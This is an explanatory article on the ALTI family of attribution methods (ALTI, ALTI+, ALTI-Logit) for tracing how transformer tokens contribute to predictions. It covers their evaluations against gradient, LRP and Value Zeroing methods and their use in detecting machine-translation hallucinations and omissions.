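# ALTI, ALTI+ and ALTI-Logit: Marta R. Costa-jussà's research on tracing what a translation model relies on

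## How ALTI measures what each word contributes

ALTI, ALTI+ and ALTI-Logit are three methods for estimating how much each input word contributes to the output of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current machine translation systems and language models. A transformer converts text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, after which the influence of any one input word is hard to trace. Researchers call a score for that influence an attribution. Translation models sometimes produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with the original, and attributions are one way to check whether the model used the original at all.

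*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) introduced ALTI, short for Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) extended it to complete translation models as ALTI+, and *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to the choice of a particular word as ALTI-Logit. Javier Ferrando is the first author of all three papers and Marta R. Costa-jussà the last. She was at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) for the first paper and at Meta for the next two, and her co-authors were at UPC for all three. She was still at Meta in March 2026, when *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) listed her as one of two technical leads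 of a translation system for more than 1,600 languages.

### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and represents each token by a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A translation model has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes in the source sentence and updates each token's vector, layer by layer, using the other tokens. The decoder then produces the translation one token at a time, using the encoder's final vectors and the target prefix, the part of the translation already produced. BERT, a widely used language model and the main test case for ALTI, has only an encoder.

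Attention mixes information from different tokens within an encoder layer. For each position, the layer computes a weight for every token in the sentence, and the weights add up to 1. It multiplies each token's value vector (the token's incoming vector after a learned linear transformation) by that token's weight and adds up the results. Several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights, and the layer combines their outputs. The residual connection then adds the position's own incoming vector to the combined output. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies learned scaling factors and offsets. These steps form the attention block. A feed-forward network, with its own residual connection and normalisation, then processes each position separately.

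A token's contribution depends on both its attention weight and the length of its value vector, but many researchers have measured importance by the weights alone, which are easy to extract. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021), the precursor of ALTI, examined the weights the decoder gives to the source sentence. It found that they concentrate on uninformative tokens whose value vectors are close to zero, notably the end-of-sentence token. For example, a weight of 0.8 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08 to the sum, while a weight of 0.2 on a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 1. Ranking these two tokens by weight would put the smaller contribution first.

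The full title of that paper adds that attention weights "Largely Explain Model Predictions". The two halves of the title are compatible, since weights can disagree with human word pairings and still reflect what the model used. Ferrando drew this distinction in a March 2021 survey, *Major Breakthroughs in... Interpretability in Neural Machine Translation (IV)*, using terms from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness, which ALTI aims for, is how accurately the explanation reflects the basis of the model's prediction.

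Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, which has a large effect. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, estimated how much of the attention block's output at a position comes from other positions. Using attention weights alone, they got an average of 97% for BERT. When they also counted the value vectors, the residual connection and layer normalisation, the average fell to about 19%.

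### From transformed vectors to shares

ALTI starts from an identity that Kobayashi and colleagues derived. For position i in a sentence of J tokens,

y_i = T_i(x_1) + T_i(x_2) + … + T_i(x_J) + bias terms

where x_j is the vector of token j as it enters the layer and y_i is the attention block's output. T_i(x_j) is the transformed vector, the part of that output that comes from token j. To obtain it, one takes token j's value vector in each head, multiplies it by the attention weight, sums over the heads after each head's output projection, and applies the linear part of layer normalisation. When j = i, the residual vector goes in as well. The bias terms are learned constants that belong to no token.

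The decomposition is exact even though layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which is not a linear operation. For any given input, the standard deviation is a fixed number, and with that number held fixed, the rest of the step is linear apart from a constant offset.

What remains is to decide how much each transformed vector contributed to the sum. Kobayashi and colleagues used its Euclidean length. Ferrando and colleagues use its distance from the output instead, on the reasoning that a vector closer to y accounts for more of it. Dropping the subscript i, the calculation for one position runs as follows:

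1. Measure the Manhattan distance between the output and each transformed vector, d_j = ‖y − T(x_j)‖₁. This is the sum of the absolute differences, entry by entry.
2. Convert distance into a score, s_j = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − d_j), where ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of y. A vector that lies farther from y than the origin does scores zero.
3. Divide each score by the total, c_j = s_j / (s_1 + … + s_J), so that the shares add up to 1.

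Suppose an output y = (4, 2) is the sum of the vectors (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0), with no bias terms. Its ℓ₁ norm, ‖y‖₁, is 6.

| Transformed vector | Distance to y | Score | ALTI share | Euclidean length | Share by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 4/7 (57%) | 3.16 | 49% |
| (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3/7 (43%) | 2.24 | 35% |
| (−1, 0) | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 16% |

The third vector points away from the final sum. Measuring contributions by length does not account for direction, so it attributes 16% of the result to this vector.

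Ferrando and colleagues give two reasons for the change. The first is that a measure that ignores direction loses information about the transformed vectors, which point in widely varying directions, especially in the early layers. The vectors that enter and leave a layer tend to point in similar directions, and two tokens picked at random have a cosine similarity near 1. The second reason is that a few dimensions in these models take disproportionately large values. Euclidean distance gives these dimensions extra weight because it squares every entry, so ALTI uses Manhattan distance instead. Suppose two vectors differ by 10 in one dimension and by 1 in each of twenty others. The large difference makes up a third of the Manhattan distance (10 of 30), but 83% of the sum of squares used for Euclidean distance (100 of 120).

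### Tracing shares through the layers

The shares in each layer form a table with one row per output position and one column per input position. From the second layer on, the inputs are already mixtures of the original tokens, so ALTI traces contributions back to those tokens using rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced in 2020 in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Rollout multiplies the tables of successive layers. For each input token and final position, this multiplies the shares along every path between them and adds up the products.

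With two tokens, A and B, and two layers, the calculation looks like this:

| | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Layer 1, position B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer 2, position A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Layer 2, position B | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Both layers, position A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Both layers, position B | 0.44 | 0.56 |

Position A in the second layer draws equally on both positions in the first layer. Token A contributed 80% of position A and 40% of position B in the first layer, so its total contribution to position A in the second layer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, or 60%, compared with 50% from the second layer alone. The difference is larger for position B, where the second layer alone gives token A 10% and the two layers together give it 44%.

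Abnar and Zuidema multiplied tables of attention weights. To account for the residual connection, they averaged each table with one in which every token attends only to itself, which fixes the residual connection's share at one half everywhere. The 19% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured suggests that this gives other positions far too much influence. ALTI doesn't assume a fixed share, because the transformed vector T_i(x_i) already includes the residual vector and the distance calculation determines its weight.

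### Deletion tests

To test faithfulness, Ferrando and colleagues deleted tokens and measured how the prediction changed. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, and the probability falls to 0.40 without the tokens that a method ranks highest. The drop of 0.55 suggests that the prediction depended on those tokens. Comprehensiveness averages such drops over several cut-offs, up to the top 50% of tokens, and higher is better. Sufficiency measures the drop when only the top-ranked tokens remain. The drop is small if those tokens are enough to sustain the prediction, so lower is better.

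The tests covered BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. The models classified the sentiment of texts from three datasets: SST-2 (short sentences), IMDB (long film reviews) and Yelp (business reviews). On a fourth dataset, they predicted whether a hidden verb was singular or plural. The main alternatives to ALTI were gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector. The best of these on average was a version of integrated gradients, which adds up the sensitivity along a path from a blank input to the real one. Each cell below gives comprehensiveness and then sufficiency for BERT.

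| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |

ALTI had the best result on both measures for every model and dataset, apart from one tie in sufficiency on Yelp with another version of integrated gradients. On average it beat the version in the table by 58% in comprehensiveness and 38% in sufficiency. (The paper also gives a lower comprehensiveness for ALTI on Yelp, 0.221, in a separate comparison. The ranking would be the same.)

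Another experiment helps separate the two reasons for the new measure. Ferrando and colleagues compared Euclidean length, Euclidean distance and Manhattan distance, using rollout with all three. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.134 with Euclidean length to 0.300 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with Manhattan distance, so most of the gain seems to come from taking account of direction. For RoBERTa on IMDB, the gain was split more evenly, with scores of 0.133, 0.203 and 0.266.

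These results are strong, but part of any drop in probability may occur because a sentence with half its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that deletion measures favour methods that perturb the input, and their comparison includes none of those methods. They also show examples in which ALTI highlights phrases that gradient methods miss, such as "stomach aches" in a negative restaurant review. These examples suggest that ALTI's explanations are plausible, but add little evidence that they are faithful to the model.

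To test robustness, Ferrando and colleagues fine-tuned ten BERT models on SST-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. Such models make nearly the same predictions, so a robust method should give them nearly the same explanations. For every pair of models, the researchers measured the overlap between the top 25% of tokens and the correlation between the full rankings. ALTI gave more consistent explanations than the gradient-based methods on both measures. This is weaker evidence than the deletion results, though, because a method can be consistently wrong, and two models can reach the same answer in different ways.

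### Limits of the method

Step 2 of the calculation sets negative influence to zero. A token with negative influence therefore looks the same as a token that did nothing, which can matter when the question is why a model nearly chose something else. The cut-off can also give a score of zero to a vector that points in the right direction. Suppose y = (4, 2) is the sum of (8, 4) and (−4, −2). The first vector points in the same direction as y, but it overshoots so far that its distance from y is 6 and its score is zero. ALTI therefore works less well when the output is the sum of large vectors that partly cancel.

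Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier that turns the last layer's vector into a decision. ALTI traces only how tokens mix on the way to that layer, so it gives one set of attributions per input, regardless of the class being explained. Gradient-based methods can explain each class separately. ALTI-Logit later addressed this limitation for word choice.

ALTI's most contested omission is the feed-forward network. In *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023) point out that these networks hold most of an encoder's parameters and can change the attention block's output considerably. Their alternative, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward network. The token's score is the cosine distance between the layer's original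 and new outputs.

Mohebbi and colleagues compared the methods on BERT, using sentences in which one cue word determines the correct form of a hidden word. They removed each token in turn, recorded how far the probability of the correct form fell, and correlated those drops with each method's scores, aggregated over all layers. Value Zeroing reached a rank correlation of 0.26 for the pre-trained model and 0.31 for a version fine-tuned on the task, while ALTI reached 0.17 and 0.19. An older method that multiplies attention weights by the length of the value vectors did slightly better than ALTI on the pre-trained model (0.19) and worse on the fine-tuned one (0.14). ALTI did even worse in a layer-by-layer test, which checked whether the layers in which a method gives the cue word a large share are also the layers whose vectors best encode singular or plural. The correlation was 0.65 for Value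 Zeroing on the pre-trained model and −0.01 for ALTI's single-layer scores.

"Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer" reports that adding the normalisation that follows the feed-forward network to ALTI's calculation made a negligible difference to the deletion results on SST-2 across the ten BERT models, with similar patterns elsewhere. This does not settle the matter, because the calculation still left out the feed-forward network itself. That network works on each position separately and moves nothing between tokens, which is an argument for leaving it out. But it is not linear, so it could amplify what one token contributed to a vector while suppressing what another did, which would make ALTI's shares wrong.

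On the other hand, Value Zeroing differs from ALTI in more than its treatment of the feed-forward network, so its better correlations do not show that ALTI does worse because it omits that network. A correlation of 0.31 is also not high. The deletion tests reward a method for finding the few most important tokens, while a rank correlation depends on the order of all of them. A reasonable reading is that ALTI identifies the most important tokens well when aggregated over the whole model, but that its single-layer tables and its ordering of minor tokens deserve less trust.

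Two further assumptions affect the whole family, including Value Zeroing. The first is that the attention weights are given, so none of these methods counts the influence a token has by steering attention towards another token. The second comes from rollout, which treats each vector as a linear combination of the vectors in the layer below, as Ferrando and colleagues state in the ALTI-Logit paper. In the two-layer example, position B was 40% token A, and the calculation assumed that anything drawn from position B was also 40% token A. A real layer may use only the part of B's vector that came from A, or only the part that did not, but the product of the tables would be the same in both cases.

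Checking for this requires intervening on the model's internal vectors, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà did in a 2024 study of verb agreement. They found a direction in the vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model, that encodes whether an English subject is singular or plural. By intervening with that direction while the model processed Spanish, they flipped the grammatical number of the verb it predicted.

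## Separating source from prefix, and explaining one word choice

ALTI traces contributions through an encoder, where each layer's only input is the vectors from the layer below. A translation model's decoder has two inputs, the target prefix and the source sentence, and it takes in the encoder's final vectors again at every layer. Simply multiplying the layers' tables together doesn't account for this extra input. ALTI+ combines the contributions of both inputs into one set of shares that add up to 1 for each predicted token. The source contribution is the sum of the source sentence's shares.

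### How ALTI+ divides the shares

A decoder layer has two attention blocks. Self-attention mixes the vectors of the target prefix. Cross-attention then adds information from the encoder's final vectors, while a residual connection carries the result of self-attention past this step. Everything the prefix contributes to the layer therefore reaches the cross-attention output through that residual connection. Ferrando and colleagues use this to compute the shares for one position:

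1. Split the cross-attention output into one transformed vector for each encoder output and one for the residual, and convert their distances into shares as ALTI does.
2. Split the self-attention output in the same way, which gives each prefix token's share of the residual.
3. Multiply the residual's share by each of those prefix shares.
4. Multiply the shares of the encoder outputs by ALTI's table for the whole encoder, which traces them back to the source tokens.

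For example, suppose cross-attention gives the two encoder outputs 0.2 and 0.1 and the residual 0.7, and self-attention divides the residual's share 60/40 between two prefix tokens, which get 0.42 and 0.28. If the first encoder output is 70% source token A and 30% source token B, and the second is 20% A and 80% B, then A gets 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.16 and B gets 0.14. The encoder table affects how the 0.3 is split between the source tokens but not the total, because each of its rows adds up to 1.

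From the second layer on, the prefix vectors contain source information. ALTI+ multiplies each prefix position's share by the source contribution that position has accumulated, then adds the new layer's source share. Suppose every position has a source share of 0.3 after the first layer, and the second layer draws 0.4 from the source and 0.6 from the prefix. The total source contribution is then 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.58, and the prefix contribution is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42.

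The totals depend on the number of layers. If every layer drew 0.3 from the source, the prefix's share would be 0.7⁶, or about 12%, after six layers and about 1% after twelve. A source contribution of 60% therefore means little on its own, and comparisons are safest within one model.

Because ALTI+ also scores individual prefix tokens, it can show dependencies within the translation. In a Spanish–English example from M2M, a translation model for 100 languages, "Williams" drew on "Mr." and "into" drew on "introducing". The tags that specify which languages M2M should use contributed almost equally to every output token, except for proper nouns and borrowed words such as "hobby". Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the model needs the tags less for words that appear in several languages.

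### An earlier way to measure source contribution

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) had already separated source from prefix in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the logit, the raw score a model gives a candidate token before scores become probabilities, and distributes it backwards through the network. Each unit passes its score to the units that feed it, in proportion to what they added, so the total should stay constant. At every decoder layer, part of the score passes to the encoder. The source contribution is the total score that reaches the source tokens.

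Voita and colleagues applied this to English–French models and averaged over 1,000 sentence pairs at a time. The source contribution fell as the translation grew longer and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source. When the researchers fed a model an unrelated prefix, the source contribution dropped at every position, even if the prefix was only one token long.

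LRP takes more computation than ALTI+, so Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022) chose ALTI+ in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, even though Elena Voita was the first author of the LRP paper. LRP's constant total is also partly artificial, because this version of LRP does not preserve the total inside attention layers and restores it afterwards by rescaling the scores (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*).

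### Checks on ALTI+

Ferrando and colleagues compared ALTI+'s cross-attention scores with human word pairings for 508 German–English sentence pairs. Alignment error rate (AER) measures the disagreement between the two, so lower is better. The researchers trained a six-layer model with five random seeds and took the scores from the fifth layer, since earlier work had found the clearest pairings in the second-to-last layer.

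| Cross-attention score | AER |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7 |
| Length of the weighted value vectors | 41.4 |
| Length, with residual and normalisation | 42.5 |
| ALTI+ | 38.8 |

ALTI+ did best, but an error rate of 38.8 is still high. The test also covers only one layer's source scores, so it does not measure whether ALTI+ divides the total correctly between source and prefix. Agreement with human pairings is also better evidence that the scores are plausible than that they are faithful to the model.

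Tracing a source share back to a particular word makes most sense if each encoder output still mainly represents its own word. In the German–English model, an average of 41% of each final encoder vector came from the input token at the same position. The figure for M2M was above 47%, even though its encoder has twelve layers. An earlier study of another encoder, by Gino Brunner and colleagues, estimated this contribution at only about 10%. The higher estimates have some independent support, because their changes from layer to layer closely match a 2019 analysis that used a different measure, the mutual information between input tokens and their later vectors. On average, more than half of each encoder vector still comes from other words, so ALTI+ needs the encoder table to assign source shares to the right tokens.

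Cross-attention can put large weights on the end-of-sentence token, whose value vector is near zero. An attention head cannot give zero weight to the whole source sentence, because its weights must add up to 1, but when it puts most of its weight on this token, cross-attention adds almost nothing and the residual dominates. Ferrando and Costa-jussà had already noticed that the token's weights rise for particles and word endings, which depend heavily on the prefix.

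Using ALTI+, Ferrando and colleagues measured the residual's share directly and found that it correlated strongly with the weight on the end-of-sentence token in almost every layer, especially the last ones. They conclude that attention to this token is a way to skip the source. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, since moving weight to a near-zero vector leaves less for the other source tokens. The result is good evidence for what these weights do, but not for why training produced them.

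Voita and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result with LRP, finding that the end-of-sentence token influenced the translation more than any other source token. Both findings could be right. ALTI+ measured what the encoder's vector at that position added to a decoder layer, while LRP traced influence back to the input token, which can also affect the translation through other encoder vectors. Voita and colleagues also passed scores back through the calculation of the attention weights, so LRP can count a token's effect on those weights, an effect that ALTI+ leaves out.

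### From a vector to a word

Like ALTI, ALTI+ stops at the final vector, so it cannot explain why the model predicted one word rather than another. Ferrando and colleagues addressed this in the ALTI-Logit paper, mainly with decoder-only language models, which continue a text from left to right.

In these models, each attention block and feed-forward network adds its output to the vector at the current position. The final vector is the sum of the starting vector and all these additions. To get a word's logit, the model multiplies the final vector by a vector of learned weights for that word. Since this step is linear, one can multiply each addition separately and see how much it raised or lowered the logit:

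logit of w = starting vector's part + feed-forward parts + attention parts

The transformed vectors from the previous section split each attention part further, by token. Unlike ALTI's shares, these amounts can be negative.

Each attention part comes from a vector inside the network that is already a mixture of input tokens. ALTI-Logit uses ALTI's tables to divide that part among those tokens. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two such vectors add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The input token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, so it receives 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. A simpler variant, called Logit, skips this step and assigns each vector's whole amount to the token at that vector's position.

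Many tokens raise the logits of several candidate words. For example, tokens that make a verb likely raise the logits of both "has" and "have". To explain a choice between them, ALTI-Logit subtracts each token's contribution to the rival word from its contribution to the chosen one, following a framework that Kayo Yin and Graham Neubig introduced in 2022. If "report" adds 3 to "has" and 1 to "have", its contrastive score is 2. That difference alone would make "has" about seven times as likely as "have", because the difference between two words' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

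Ferrando and colleagues applied this to "A report about the Impressionists has". ALTI-Logit attributed the choice of "has" over "have" to "report", the word that determines the verb's number. Two gradient-based methods failed to single out that word, as did erasure, which removes one token at a time and measures the change in the prediction.

### Tests on grammar

The main tests generalised this example. Each sentence had a correct and an incorrect continuation, and a rule identified the earlier word that decided which was correct. The researchers ranked all earlier tokens by score and took the reciprocal rank of the deciding word: 1 if it came first, ½ if second, and so on. They tested three sizes of GPT-2, two of BLOOM and one of OPT, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows average results for the smallest GPT-2 model on some of the tests, ordered by the average distance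 in tokens between the deciding word and the prediction.

| Test | Distance | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun after "this" or "these" | 1 | 0.646 | 0.737 | 0.350 | 0.363 | 0.459 |
| The same, with an adjective between | 2.1 | 0.807 | 0.951 | 0.610 | 0.263 | 0.397 |
| "Himself" or "herself" | 3.2 | 0.964 | 0.827 | 0.959 | 0.793 | 0.699 |
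| "Also" or "ever" after "even" | 3.2 | 0.417 | 0.445 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.599 |
| Verb after a distracting noun | 3.9 | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.557 | 0.617 | 0.488 |
| Name of the recipient | 14.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 0.245 |
| Verb in longer natural sentences | 16.4 | 0.566 | 0.454 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.249 |

ALTI-Logit and Logit were clearly better than the alternatives overall, but both scored below random ranking on the test with "even". Tracing contributions back to the input made little difference on the nine sets of short constructed sentences, where ALTI-Logit averaged 0.74 and Logit 0.73. On four sets of natural sentences, with distances of 8 to 16.4 tokens, ALTI-Logit averaged 0.60 and Logit 0.51. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that tracing helps most when the evidence is far away.

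Arras and colleagues found that, for the natural sentences, the 2023 test had treated the first subject in each sentence as the deciding word, even when the verb belonged to a different subject. With corrected data, ALTI-Logit reached 0.81 on the small GPT-2 model instead of about 0.60. The method is therefore better than its original results implied, but the evidence for its advantage at long distances is weaker, because Arras and colleagues did not test plain Logit and both variants were perfect at finding the recipient's name, which was 14.9 tokens away on average. The best remaining evidence is the test with a distracting noun, where the distance averaged only 3.9 tokens.

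ALTI-Logit still does not trace what feed-forward networks add to a logit back to any input token, though it does count the amount. In one GPT-2 model, a single component of a feed-forward network raised the logit of "movie" relative to "movies" after "William described this". That effect presumably depends on "this", but ALTI-Logit gives "this" no credit for it. The omission may help explain why both variants did worse when the noun came directly after "this" or "these" than when an adjective stood between them. With an adjective in between, attention has to carry the information to the next position, where ALTI-Logit can count it.

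Ferrando and colleagues also applied the logit calculation to translation. For each source position, they measured how much cross-attention in a single layer raised the logit of the correct word. Unlike full ALTI-Logit, this doesn't trace contributions back through the layers. In the best layer, the AER was 26.0 for the German–English model and 27.3 for M2M, compared with 38.8 and 36.4 for the distance-based scores. Much of the gain probably comes from measuring which source words supported the correct word, whether or not the model would have chosen it, rather than which source words shaped the vector.

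### Later comparisons

Ferrando and colleagues recommend ALTI-Logit as a "debugging tool" for use alongside other methods, and warn against treating it as a definitive explanation. They also acknowledge that it involves no causal intervention. It calculates what a token added during one run of the model, not what would have happened if that token or an internal vector had been different. The test with recipients' names gives the method some indirect support, because ALTI-Logit found large contributions in layers 10 and 11 of the small GPT-2 model from attention heads that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already identified through interventions.

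Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to Llama, Meta's family of language models, by adapting it to Llama's forms of attention and normalisation. They compared it with two versions of LRP, standard LRP and AttnLRP, on 29,000 examples of verb agreement. Both versions trace scores through the feed-forward networks. AttnLRP also traces them through the attention weights, which ALTI-Logit and standard LRP treat as fixed. The results below are mean reciprocal ranks on the examples that each model got right.

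| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | 0.808 | 0.852 | 0.623 | 0.557 |
| LRP | 0.706 | 0.754 | 0.533 | 0.622 |
| AttnLRP | 0.634 | 0.658 | 0.814 | 0.764 |
| Random | 0.360 | 0.360 | 0.326 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit was the best method on GPT-2, but AttnLRP was far ahead on Llama. The paths that ALTI-Logit leaves out don't seem to explain this reversal, because AttnLRP includes them on GPT-2 too, where it came last of the three methods. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, but they noticed that on Llama, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the marker at the start of the text as well as to the verb's subject.

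These tests measure agreement with grammar, so AttnLRP's lead doesn't establish that it is more faithful. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how well LRP approximates the effect of removing one token at a time. It suggests that LRP may approximate this effect less accurately because of how it handles the softmax, which turns raw attention scores into weights, and steps that multiply two computed quantities. For Llama, AttnLRP looks like the better choice for finding grammatical evidence, but a deletion test would be a useful check on either method.

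Recent work on translation by language models studies attention heads instead of input words, and intervenes on them. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of individual heads in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found small, largely separate groups of heads for the target language and for the sentence's meaning. Steering about 1% of heads from each group produced translations comparable to those from an explicit instruction. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) found that the heads relevant to translation in two 8-billion-parameter models were largely the same across 56 directions.

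## Using source contribution to detect hallucinations and omissions

A translation unrelated to the source sentence should have a low source contribution. To look for such translations, one averages the source contributions of all the output tokens and flags translations with a low average. If four output tokens have source contributions of 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the translation scores 0.4. The calculation requires access to the internals of the translation model, but no reference translation or second model.

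### Induced hallucinations

Ferrando and colleagues first tested source contribution as a sign of hallucination on their German–English model. Because hallucinations are rare, the researchers provoked them by inserting the token for unknown words into the target prefix. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a case as a hallucination if the normal translation scored at least 20 and the one made with the inserted token scored at most 3. Source contribution dropped sharply in these cases.

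This result is hard to generalise. The disturbance was in the prefix, and ALTI+ measures the source's share relative to the prefix's, so a strange prefix might lower the source's share whether or not the model hallucinates. A very low BLEU score also doesn't distinguish hallucinations from other very bad translations.

The same paper found that source contribution in M2M was much lower when translating from English into Zulu and Xhosa, which have fewer than a million training sentence pairs, than in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that a prefix in a low-resource language affects the model much as the unknown-word token does, making it more likely to rely too little on the source, though they say this needs more research. Another possible reason is that Zulu and Xhosa have long words that the model generates in several pieces, and the later pieces depend heavily on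 the earlier ones.

### Natural hallucinations

Dale and colleagues, with Costa-jussà as last author, ran the first test on hallucinations that a model had produced without any disturbance. They used a dataset by Nuno Guerreiro, Elena Voita and André Martins, who had translated 1.8 million German sentences into English and selected suspicious translations with ten detection methods. Professional annotators labelled 3,415 of these and found 323 hallucinations and 1,044 less severe errors. A hallucination is fully detached if none of its content comes from the source, and strongly detached if a large part of its content does not.

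The main baseline was sequence log-probability, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave each token it wrote. Dale and colleagues also tested external models. LaBSE converts sentences in different languages into vectors and measures how similar they are, while COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a reference. The table gives two measures, in percent. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen hallucination as more suspicious than a randomly chosen translation that isn't one, so random guessing would score 50. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations.

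| Method | AUC, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached | Precision, all hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 98.7 | 84.9 | 67.4 | 12.5 |
| Log-probability | 93.5 | 83.0 | 31.0 | 13.9 |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 25.9 |
| COMET-QE | 66.1 | 70.2 | 6.0 | 14.2 |

ALTI+ detected fully detached hallucinations with more than twice the precision of log-probability and nearly matched LaBSE. It was of little practical use for detecting hallucinations in general. These made up 9.5% of the 3,415 translations in the dataset, but catching 90% of them with ALTI+ would require flagging about 2,300 translations.

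Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging source contribution over a whole translation can hide partial hallucinations. For example, if correct tokens have a source contribution of 0.6 and hallucinated ones 0.2, a fully detached translation averages 0.2, but one with three hallucinated tokens out of ten averages 0.48, which could easily be mistaken for a normal translation's score. The scores of strongly detached hallucinations did form two clusters, one near the fully detached cases and one near ordinary errors, but the researchers did not check whether the proportion of hallucinated words explains the split.

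Two features of the dataset limit these results. The annotators saw only translations that a detector had already flagged as suspicious. Hallucinations are much rarer in ordinary use, so precision would be lower there. The hallucinations are also less varied than their number suggests. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) noticed that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" appears 104 times as the translation of unrelated sentences.

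### Choosing a better translation

After flagging a hallucination, a system can translate the source again. Dale and colleagues generated ten alternatives with Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network so that each run gives a different translation. They then chose the one with the highest source contribution, or the best score from another method.

Three annotators compared the results for 200 source sentences. Of the original translations, 55% were hallucinations and 20% were correct. Selecting by source contribution (ALTI+) raised the share of correct translations to 49%, compared with 54% for COMET-QE and 56% for LaBSE. All three methods cut the hallucination rate by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. ALTI+ and COMET-QE did not differ significantly on either measure, but LaBSE yielded significantly more correct translations than ALTI+.

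This makes ALTI+ a reasonable choice for languages that the external models don't cover. However, the annotators did not judge a random pick from the ten alternatives, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from generating new translations and how much from choosing among them. Source contribution is also a poor guide for choosing among good translations. When the original translation was already correct, selecting by ALTI+ slightly lowered the average score on COMET, an automatic quality measure, from 0.27 to 0.25, so it makes sense to rewrite only the translations that a detector has flagged.

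### Eighteen translation directions

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), again with Costa-jussà as last author, extended the test to 18 translation directions. The translations came from a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 translation model for 200 languages. The dataset pairs English with five high-resource languages (Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Spanish) and three low-resource ones (Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba). It also covers Spanish–Yoruba, for which the model had no direct training data. Professional translators marked hallucinated and omitted words in 144 to 197 sentence pairs per direction.

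*OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) lists the scores for each direction alongside those of its own detector, also called OTTAWA, which looks for words with no counterpart in the other language. The table shows the percentage of pairs of translations of different severity that each method ranked correctly, with 50 again equivalent to guessing. BLASER 2.0-QE is a quality estimator based on multilingual sentence vectors. The third row is a version of ALTI+ for omissions, explained below.

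| Method | Hallucinations, high-resource | Hallucinations, low-resource | Omissions, high-resource | Omissions, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 88 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ALTI+ | 78 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
| ALTI+, omission version | 59 | 57 | 78 | 73 |
| LaBSE | 89 | 66 | 76 | 67 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 89 | 79 | 80 | 67 |
| OTTAWA | 91 | 67 | 81 | 76 |

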